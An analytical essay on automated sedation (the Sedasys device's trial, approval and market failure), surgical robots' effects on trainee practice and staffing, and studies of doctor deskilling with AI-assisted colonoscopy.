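Pambianco and colleagues published the main trial in 2011. It randomly assigned 1,000 adults at eight American centres to Sedasys or to midazolam with an opioid. In both groups, a nurse without training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction. The main measure combined how far a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90% with how long it stayed there, so five points below for 20 seconds would score 100. The FDA's summary gives these results for the colonoscopy patients:

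| Outcome | Sedasys (358 patients) | Midazolam and opioid (363 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Average low-oxygen score | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Oxygen below 90% for more than 15 seconds | 5% | 15% |
| Breathing stopped for more than 30 seconds | 35% | 33% |
| Average recovery time | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Doctors' satisfaction, out of 100 | 92.4 | 75.8 |
| Patients' satisfaction, out of 100 | 92.5 | 90.5 |

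Among the 279 gastroscopy patients, the difference in the low-oxygen score was small enough to be due to chance. Recovery was again about twice as fast with Sedasys. Patients' satisfaction differed significantly only when the researchers combined the results for the two procedures, and the gain was small, at two points out of 100.

Patients stopped breathing about equally often in both groups, yet those on Sedasys ran low on oxygen much less. The automatic oxygen supply may explain this better than the control of propofol. Every patient in the comparison group received at least two litres of oxygen a minute, but Sedasys raised the flow to eight or twelve litres as soon as a patient's oxygen level dropped. A hospital could perhaps have got some of the benefit by automating only the oxygen supply.

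Sedation went deeper than intended in 12 patients on Sedasys and 5 in the other group. This difference could be due to chance, but the FDA gave it a lot of weight.

No one in the trial died, but it was too small to detect rare deaths. By the rule of three, no deaths among 496 Sedasys patients rules out only a death rate above about 0.6%, or one in 165. If the machine killed one patient in 10,000, there would still be a 95% chance of seeing no deaths in a trial this size. Americans have about 14 million colonoscopies a year, so that rate would mean up to 1,400 deaths annually. The trial also excluded people with diagnosed sleep apnoea or severe obesity, whose airways are more likely to close under sedation. In a commentary on KevinMD (2013), a doctor accepted that severe harm might be rare and the savings favourable on average, but added that the balance looks different "if the poor outcome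 happens to be yours".

### Refused in 2010, approved in 2013

The FDA decided in 2002 that Sedasys would be a Class III device, so Ethicon had to seek premarket approval. Ethicon applied in March 2008. An advisory panel voted 8 to 2 in favour in 2009, with conditions, but the FDA refused approval in 2010. Tsikitas reports in *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* that Johnson & Johnson appealed.

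The FDA's main objection was that the cases of unexpectedly deep sedation did not support letting more kinds of staff give propofol. Ethicon had proposed to train them, but it had not tested how the training affected patients' outcomes. The agency also wanted trial data with anaesthetists in the comparison group, according to Becker's ASC's *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*, and the company replied that nobody had raised this before. The trial's comparison with midazolam could not show whether a nurse with a machine gave propofol as safely as an anaesthetist did, but the FDA had held six meetings with Ethicon before the trial and could have said so then.

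Johnson & Johnson dropped its appeal when the agency agreed to reconsider, and the agency approved Sedasys on 3 May 2013. The approval covered only minimal to moderate sedation, in which patients still respond to speech or touch, for colonoscopy and gastroscopy in adults who were healthy or had mild illness. One trained member of the team had to manage the sedation and do nothing else. An anaesthetist had to be on site, ready to respond to an emergency.

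The two studies set a demanding test for removing that last condition. In one, with 866 patients, a single confirmed failure by staff to respond to an alarm would have kept the condition in place. The other would enrol 7,430 patients to show, with 99% confidence, that anaesthetists had to rescue no more than one patient in 1,000. Counting rescues was a good choice because they are more common than deaths and happen earlier, so a study can detect a danger sooner.

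### The case for an anaesthetist in the room

Anaesthetists' strongest argument was that a patient could come to harm even if Sedasys worked correctly. If the patient stopped breathing, the machine would sound an alarm and stop the pump, but the propofol already in the blood would keep working for several minutes. Propofol has no antidote, unlike midazolam, which doctors can reverse with another drug. Somebody would have to lift the patient's chin to open the airway, or force air into the lungs with a mask and bag, before lack of oxygen damaged the brain, and Sedasys could do neither. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) made a similar point in 2010, objecting that the device could not prevent or manage loss of consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*.

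An anaesthetist handles airways every working day. Ethicon's training programme was an online course and five simulated scenarios, and a team whose machine worked well would seldom get to practise airway skills on a patient. If the anaesthetist was down the corridor, the patient depended on this team for the first minute or two of an airway problem.

Anaesthetists also had money at stake, but that does not make the argument wrong. The argument is weaker because many patients would not have had an anaesthetist anyway. Nurses across the country were already sedating patients with midazolam, and Sedasys did well by comparison. The researchers attributed a drop in oxygen to the drugs in 27 patients on midazolam and one on Sedasys, and the only patient who needed a mask and bag was in the midazolam group.

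It is also uncertain whether anaesthetists make colonoscopy safer overall. *Anesthesia Use for Colonoscopy Attracts New Scrutiny* (Ready, 2016) describes a study of more than three million colonoscopies in which complications within 30 days were 13% more common when an anaesthesia specialist was involved. The patients were not randomly assigned, so those with anaesthetists may have been sicker. But deep sedation could plausibly contribute to complications, because a deeply sedated patient cannot complain when the camera presses too hard on the bowel wall.

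### What each kind of sedation cost

Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per procedure, while an anaesthetist's fee could reach $2,000, according to *Sedation device could replace doctors* (Americus Times-Recorder, 2015). Tobe's *Sedasys, a robotic anesthesiologist* gives the usual range for an anaesthetist as $600 to $2,000. Midazolam sedation by the gastroenterologist's own team had no comparable price, because American insurers at the time generally included it in the fee for the procedure.

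The saving was probably smaller than these prices suggest. One estimate put spending on anaesthesia for colonoscopies at $1.1 billion in 2009, when anaesthetists attended about 30% of them. With 14 million colonoscopies a year, that comes to about $260 for each one an anaesthetist attended. The figures come from different studies and may not count the same procedures, but insurers evidently paid much less on average than the fees reporters quoted.

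The argument about access was stronger. Michael Basista, a gastroenterologist in Toledo, Ohio, told the newspaper that his hospital had too few anaesthetists, so he usually gave patients midazolam himself. It left them groggy for the rest of the day, and they forgot what he told them about their results. Patients sedated by Sedasys were ready to leave in 15 minutes, and the hospital hoped to add two or three procedures to a day of 15.

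The newspaper's account of one colonoscopy also shows how much work the machine left for people. It slowed or stopped the drug at the mildest sign of trouble, and a nurse had to keep telling the patient to breathe deeply until the alarm cleared, even though the patient's readings were fine. This caution protects patients, but it could cause alert fatigue in the one person whose job is to respond.

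### Why so few hospitals bought it

Sedasys went on sale in the United States in October 2014. By May 2015 four hospitals were using it, and that month Ethicon began a recall because disinfectants not listed in its instructions had degraded the plastic of the control unit. In March 2016 the company announced that it would stop selling the machine. It told Ready that the decision was not due to safety concerns and that it wanted to invest in products with more growth. Gapinski, in *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, notes that Johnson & Johnson had just announced about 3,000 job cuts in its device business.

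The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* attributes the failure of Sedasys to a lack of demand, and lists the ASA's opposition among the causes. Anaesthetists' opposition probably harmed the machine mainly by encouraging a narrow approval. They had lobbied against it for years, but once approval looked likely, the ASA stopped trying to block it and pressed for strict guidelines. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who co-chaired the society's committee on Sedasys, was preparing to try the machine at his own hospital in Chicago when Ethicon withdrew it.

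That approval removed much of the reason to buy Sedasys, because a hospital still needed an anaesthetist on site. Clinics without one, which had the most to gain, could not use it at all. Seven of the eight centres in the trial were outpatient surgery or endoscopy centres, the kind of place where this requirement would be hardest to meet.

Many doctors also wanted deeper sedation. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, give three reasons for the failure: the machine could lower the dose by itself but not raise it, its dosing schedule was too slow for brief procedures, and moderate sedation satisfied neither patients nor doctors. A three-minute opening dose is a long wait before a gastroscopy that may take only a few minutes. Doctors in the trial did give Sedasys 92 out of 100 for satisfaction, but they were comparing it with midazolam. A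 gastroenterologist used to patients kept still by an anaesthetist would have found it worse.

Payment is the most convincing explanation, because both kinds of customer had a financial reason not to use the machine. Where anaesthetists gave the sedation, they billed the insurer separately, so a hospital that switched to Sedasys took on a new cost while the insurer kept the saving. Some gastroenterologists also profited from anaesthesia, according to an editorial that Ready quotes. Where nurses gave midazolam, Sedasys added at least $150 to the cost of a procedure, but the hospital's fee stayed the same. At Toledo's volume, this would be $2,550 for 17 procedures in a day or $2,700 for 18. To cover that, each of the two or three extra colonoscopies would have to bring in roughly $900 to $1,300 beyond its own costs, before any saving on recovery nurses.

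Use of anaesthetists for colonoscopy had risen from about 14% in 2003 to nearly 50% in 2013. Patients and doctors were moving towards deeper, more expensive sedation, and few of them paid the difference directly. Better payment rules might have rescued Sedasys in hospitals like Toledo's, but probably not where doctors were already used to deep sedation. Sedasys was on the market for only seventeen months, which was a short time to find out. Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, wanted to keep its machines but had to phase them out without the manufacturer's support.

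### Automated anaesthesia in 2026

Automation has since advanced mainly in operating rooms, where an anaesthetist is already present. In 2022 the FDA approved GE Healthcare's End-tidal Control software, which had been sold in Europe since 2010. The anaesthetist sets targets for the oxygen and anaesthetic gas in the patient's exhaled breath, and the software adjusts the supply to reach them. According to TopMedTalk's *ANESTHESIOLOGY® 2026* (2026), the software disengages when conditions become unsafe, returning control to the anaesthetist, who is trained to take over.

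Anaesthetists in many countries use pumps that calculate the propofol infusion needed to reach a chosen concentration in the body, but as of October 2026 the FDA had not approved these pumps for use in the United States. Closed-loop systems also adjust the dose according to measurements from the patient. One research robot, McSleepy, controls unconsciousness, pain relief and muscle relaxation together.

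The evidence for closed-loop systems is encouraging but limited. Eichhorn (2026), in *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"*, reports on a review of 17 trials with 1,898 patients. The systems kept patients near the target depth for 17.6% more of the time than clinicians did by hand, and patients spent less time too deeply anaesthetised. Depth was measured by the bispectral index, a number calculated from the brain's electrical activity. Many of these systems adjust the drug dose using the same index that the trials used to score them, which gave them an advantage over clinicians, who also watch blood pressure, movement and the surgery itself. Better control of the index doesn't by itself show that patients have fewer complications afterwards, which matters more.

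The ASA's position has also changed. In 2022 it commented on the FDA's draft guidance for closed-loop devices and called the operating room a particularly safe place for them (American Society of Anesthesiologists' *ASA provides recommendations to FDA on physiologic closed-loop control draft guidance* (2022)). The main objection to Sedasys was the risk of a blocked airway, which an anaesthetist already beside the patient can deal with. But with an anaesthetist present, the hospital saves little on staff unless one anaesthetist can safely cover more rooms.

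## Operating-room jobs, training and skill when robots take over tasks

Ethicon designed Sedasys so that hospitals could manage with fewer anaesthetists. Surgical robots have not yet reduced the need for surgeons, because a surgeon still controls or supervises every robot. But the robots have changed who does the work around the patient, and trainees have lost the most so far.

### The surgeon's new position

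Surgeons at a robot console see less of the patient than in open surgery. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) points out that they may not know a robotic arm has hit the patient's head unless somebody tells them. So although they make more of the movements than before, they rely more on colleagues for information.

Robots that carry out a step alone change the job again. With Aquablation, the surgeon mainly outlines the tissue to be removed and stops the bleeding, so a surgeon who learned only this procedure would never practise cutting away prostate tissue by hand. Surgeons need manual skills when the robot fails. In the randomised trial of Robodoc, surgeons who already knew the manual technique finished 13 of 74 operations by hand.

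Surgeons who train mainly on robots will have less experience of open surgery when they need it. At the conversion rate in the REAL trial (1.7%), a surgeon who did 100 robotic operations a year would switch to open surgery about twice, usually because something had already gone wrong. Unless that surgeon also did planned open operations, nearly all of their open surgery would be in emergencies.

### Why trainees practised less

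Matt Beane, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, spent two years comparing how trainees learned open and robotic surgery at five sites. He also interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In *Shadow Learning* (2018), he reports that the traditional training method, in which trainees start with easy tasks and gradually take on harder ones, worked well in open surgery. Most open operations need four hands, so the surgeon needed the trainee's help.

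A surgeon using a da Vinci robot can do nearly everything alone. *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (UC Santa Barbara, 2020) reports that trainees either stood beside the patient removing smoke and fluid or watched from a second console. When trainees did operate, surgeons "helicopter taught", constantly correcting them in front of everyone and periodically taking back control. Beane estimates that trainees got a tenth to a twentieth as much practice as in open surgery.

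He gives the example of a senior trainee who leads much of an open prostate operation. Six months later, she assists at a four-hour robotic one and is unlikely to operate for more than 15 minutes, or about 6% of the time. If she makes a mistake, the surgeon can take over by tapping a screen.

The surgeon's decision to hold a trainee back makes sense for the patient on the table, because a trainee is slower and makes more mistakes. But it harms later patients, whose surgeons will have had less practice. Surgeons had the same reason to hold trainees back in open surgery, but they needed the extra hands.

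Only a minority of the trainees became competent with the robot, and they did it by bending the rules. Some specialised in robotic surgery as early as medical school, at the expense of general training. Many practised on simulators and watched operations on YouTube. Others operated close to the limit of their ability with little expert supervision. Beane describes urology trainees who moved to departments where the senior surgeons knew the robot less well. These surgeons let the trainees operate, and even asked their advice, partly because they were less able to recognise poor work. It is bad for patients when trainees get their practice through weak supervision.

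Beane watched hundreds of operations. Fieldwork of this kind is a good way to learn why trainees practised so little, but a less reliable way to measure how much they practised. His estimate also may not apply to hospitals where robots have since become routine.

### What trainees do now, and how hospitals have responded

Researchers can now use the robot's own data to measure a trainee's share of an operation. *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* found that senior trainees did 15% of the operation by one measure and 23% by another, while junior trainees did very little. Even when dividing a ligament, one of the simpler steps, juniors did only 2% or 8% of the work, depending on the measure. Dissecting the pulmonary artery, one of the most dangerous steps, was the only step in which seventh-year trainees did significantly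 more than sixth-year trainees. Surgeons may hand over that step last, once they have seen the trainee do the others. Lung surgery is unusually risky, so trainees probably do more in simpler operations.

A second console lets the surgeon and trainee exchange control without changing seats. *Teaching landscape of robotic anatomic lung resection* covers 43,507 operations by 868 American surgeons in 2021 and 2022. They used two consoles in 42.9% of the operations, but 36.1% of the surgeons never did. The median time at the console was 124 minutes with two consoles and 105 with one. If teaching explains the whole difference, it would add almost an hour to the day of a surgeon who did three operations, but the operations with two consoles may also have been harder.

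Having a second console does not guarantee practice, since many of the trainees Beane observed sat at one and only watched. The evidence that it improves learning is also limited. *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents*, a review from April 2026, includes an experiment with 40 medical students in which those who learned on two consoles tied knots no faster than those who learned on one. Instructors also still take back control. *Intraoperative Teaching in Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, another 2026 review, describes a study in which instructors removed trainees from the console during practice on pigs.

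Simulators avoid the conflict between teaching and speed because no patient is waiting. Stanford Department of Surgery's *General Surgery Premieres New Robotic Surgery Curriculum* (2025) describes a programme in which trainees must meet requirements before they operate at the console. The programme partly aims to make surgeons confident enough to let trainees do more of each operation. Beane supports simulation but argues that trainees also need to struggle with real operations and recover from their own mistakes.

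In *Robotic surgery across surgical specialties*, an Italian survey of 735 trainees and young surgeons, 41.8% of respondents had no usable simulation software and 54.4% had no second console. In general surgery, 46% said that experienced surgeons did not teach them adequately, compared with 14% in urology. Urologists have used robots the most, so teaching may improve in other specialties as more surgeons become comfortable with robots.

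A hospital could also use the robot's data to set a minimum share of each operation for trainees and check whether surgeons kept to it. This would take up some operating time, but it would be a more direct response to the problem Beane found than buying another console.

More autonomy could worsen trainees' shortage of practice. Engineers prefer to automate short, repetitive steps with clear limits, and surgeons give such steps to beginners for the same reasons. In Beane's example of open surgery, the senior trainee lets a junior sew the last line of stitches. If a robot like STAR did the sewing, the junior would have to start with something harder.

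### Whether doctors get worse when AI helps them

Deskilling means losing a skill through lack of practice once a machine does the task. The best-known study of it in medicine is about colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspected growths on the screen, but the doctor still moves the camera and makes the decisions.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, to allow for the time doctors needed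 to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the AI software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points is about one patient in every 17, although the confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

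A randomised trial set the software's schedule, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. These patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that nobody recorded.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that detection fell because the doctors were busier, as the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. But these figures leave out screening, which had stopped, so the total workload may have risen much less. Regression to the mean is another possible explanation. The centre that started with the highest detection rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, as one would expect if its first three months had been lucky. This helps explain why detection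 fell more at some centres than at others, but it fell at all four.

The colonoscopies done with AI provide a useful clue. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these patients, which was also less than before the software arrived. An earlier randomised trial had found that this software increased detection by about a fifth. If it did so here, the rate without it should have been about 21%:

25.3% ÷ 1.2 ≈ 21.1%

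That is close to the 22.4% that the doctors achieved without it, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that doctors became worse at working without AI, which would make AI look more helpful in trials than it really is. The study cannot show which explanation is right.

Even if the doctors did get worse, lack of practice probably wasn't the reason, because they had an average of almost 28 years' experience and still did nearly half of the later colonoscopies without AI. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to working with AI become less focused and less motivated without it. If so, their performance might recover quickly once they worked without AI all the time.

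A Norwegian trial tested this more directly. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted the patients in whom doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
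|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. This is reassuring but not conclusive. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

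Pedersen and colleagues, whose study shares an author (Yuichi Mori) with the Polish one, suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and occur only while doctors alternate between working with and without AI. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), counts against this suggestion. It followed doctors at one centre who alternated in this way for three years, and their detection without AI did not decline. However, ordinary learning over three years could hide a loss of skill, and Okumura agrees in *Reply to Henry and East* that the result calls for caution.

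Overall, these three studies provide little evidence of lasting deskilling and some evidence of a temporary drop in skill. They may understate the risk in surgery, because a doctor who uses AI in colonoscopy still performs the whole procedure, while a surgeon loses practice at cutting or sewing when a robot does it. None of the studies tested the effect of losing that practice.

### Assistants and nurses

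Camera robots take over one of the assistant's tasks, and the surgeon in Santiago operated without an assistant. With da Vinci, the surgeon already moves the camera from the console.

Staff still do other work, some of it new. The bedside assistant places the ports (the tubes through which the instruments enter the body), attaches the robot to them and changes its instruments, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* notes that conventional surgical robots weigh about 1,800 pounds (820 kg) and need a large team to set up.

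Scrub technicians, who pass and look after the instruments, can see the patient's whole body, the robot's arms and the rest of the team throughout the operation. They are in effect supervisors too, because they can warn the surgeon about a collision that the console does not show. Beane found that some trainees took their technical questions to the best of these technicians instead of to the surgeon.

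Some nurses liked solving technical problems and quietly avoided open surgery so that they could work with robots. If the team has to abandon the robot during an operation, somebody must release the instruments, move the arms away and bring the equipment for open surgery, perhaps while the patient is bleeding. A nurse who has not worked on an open operation for a year will probably be slower. Hospitals could reduce this risk by rotating nurses through open surgery and rehearsing the switch to open surgery.

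The possibility of an emergency also limits how many jobs a robot can eliminate. If an operation normally needs two people at the bedside but a switch to open surgery needs four, the hospital must keep two more people close by. It saves labor only if those two can do useful work elsewhere and still arrive in time.

Beane observed tasks moving between people but did not count jobs, and there are few good figures on how robots have changed operating-room staffing. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) predicts that scrub nurses will supervise robotic assistants and that circulating nurses, who work outside the sterile area, will coordinate robots that deliver supplies. It also expects hospitals to need data scientists and robotics engineers. However, it says it is unclear which new roles will develop, apart from company representatives who monitor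 their own companies' machines. Such predictions are too uncertain to justify cutting nursing posts.

### Humanoid robots in San Diego

Humanoid robots, which have removed the gallbladders of two pigs, could replace an assistant in a different way. A human surgeon assisted a single humanoid in one operation, and two humanoids worked side by side in the other. Each robot was 5 feet (1.5 m) tall, weighed 60 pounds (27 kg) and held ordinary keyhole instruments using adapters.

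Surgeons controlled the humanoid robots' every movement, so even with two robots at the table, people still did the assistant's work from a console. Recalibrating the robots several times added work for the team, and the operations took much longer than with existing surgical robots. Shanglei Liu, one of the surgeons, expects this to improve. He told UC San Diego that the first robotic keyhole operation took six hours and that such an operation now takes 30 minutes. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) reports that use in patients is still years away.

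The engineer Michael Yip, one of the project's leaders, wants to develop an autonomous surgical assistant for places that cannot find enough staff. The team also suggests that the robots could fetch tools and clean the room after an operation. These would be better first tasks than surgery, because a nurse can immediately see when a robot has brought the wrong tool and send it back.

### Who stays beside the patient in long-distance surgery

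Yip also imagines humanoids operating in remote communities and disaster areas under the control of a distant surgeon. Long-distance surgery already takes place with other robots, but in the United States it is still something that companies are preparing for, according to Kelly (2026), in *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?*

When the surgeon is absent, staff still have to do the physical work at the bedside. An anaesthetist has to look after a patient under general anaesthesia, a trained assistant has to place the ports, attach the robot and change its instruments, and a nurse has to manage the supplies. If the connection fails, somebody must also be able to stop any bleeding and either finish the operation or close the patient safely. For most abdominal surgery, that person would have to be a surgeon.

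Long-distance surgery can bring a specialist's skill to a hospital that has a general surgeon, but it is much less suitable for one that has no surgeon. It could save a patient with a rare cancer a long journey. In a disaster area, a team able to deal with a failed connection could often do simple operations without the robot.

### Whether one surgeon could supervise several rooms

Suppose one surgeon supervises robots in three rooms, and each room needs her 10% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least two need her at the same moment is

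3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%, which is about 13 minutes in an eight-hour day. That sounds manageable, but it is more worrying from the point of view of a patient who needs her. While one room needs the surgeon, the chance that at least one of the other two also does is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

The overlap grows quickly with the number of rooms and with how much attention each one needs:

| Rooms | Overlap if each needs her 10% of the time | Overlap if each needs her 20% of the time |
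|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 18.1% |

If one surgeon supervised three rooms, many of the times when two rooms needed her at once would be harmless, because a robot waiting for approval of its plan can usually wait longer. If each room needed her urgently 1% of the time, two emergencies would coincide about 0.03% of the time, or 36 minutes in a working year of 2,000 hours. But to respond to even one emergency, she would have to be able to leave what she was doing, clean her hands, put on a fresh gown and understand an operation she had not been watching.

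The rooms may also need attention at the same time. If all three operations start at eight o'clock, all three plans will need approval at about the same time. A hospital can avoid this by staggering the starts, but a network failure or a faulty software update could still stop every robot at once.

Anaesthesia provides a real test, because American doctors who specialise in it often cover several operations, with a nurse anaesthetist or trainee in each room. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, analysed 578,815 major operations at 23 American hospitals. They matched similar patients and compared how many died or had a major complication within 30 days:

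| Average number of operations the doctor covered | Deaths or major complications |
|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 5.75% |

About one more patient in every 145 was harmed in the last group than in the first. The second increase is larger than the first, which would be expected if simultaneous demands were the cause, because each extra room adds more overlap than the one before. But the study did not record whether the doctor was busy elsewhere when a patient deteriorated. Hospitals that assign each doctor more rooms may also differ in ways that matching does not remove. Kheterpal, one of the researchers, told Michigan Medicine that others need to replicate the result.

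The calculation for robots is therefore too optimistic if it is based on the assumption that a small overlap carries a small risk. Complications increased even though someone trained in anaesthesia normally stayed with each patient. If only a robot and a nurse were in the room, nobody there could take over the surgery while the surgeon was busy.

Some surgeons already run two operating rooms at once. *Double trouble with double-booking* (Pandit, Ramachandran and Pandit, 2022) describes how junior surgeons start the less critical parts of one operation while the senior surgeon completes the critical parts of another. Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston paid more than $33 million in settlements over this practice, without admitting liability. According to *Ethics in the operating room*, a review of the debate, supporters argue that double-booking lets more patients have surgery and gives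 junior surgeons practice at advanced operations, while critics worry about inexperience, complications and loss of focus.

The argument about practice would no longer apply if robots replaced the junior surgeons. A hospital that wanted one surgeon to cover three robots could keep a trainee in each room who could stop the machine and start operating by hand. This would save less money, but the trainees would get some of the practice that Beane found they had lost, and each patient would have a doctor nearby.
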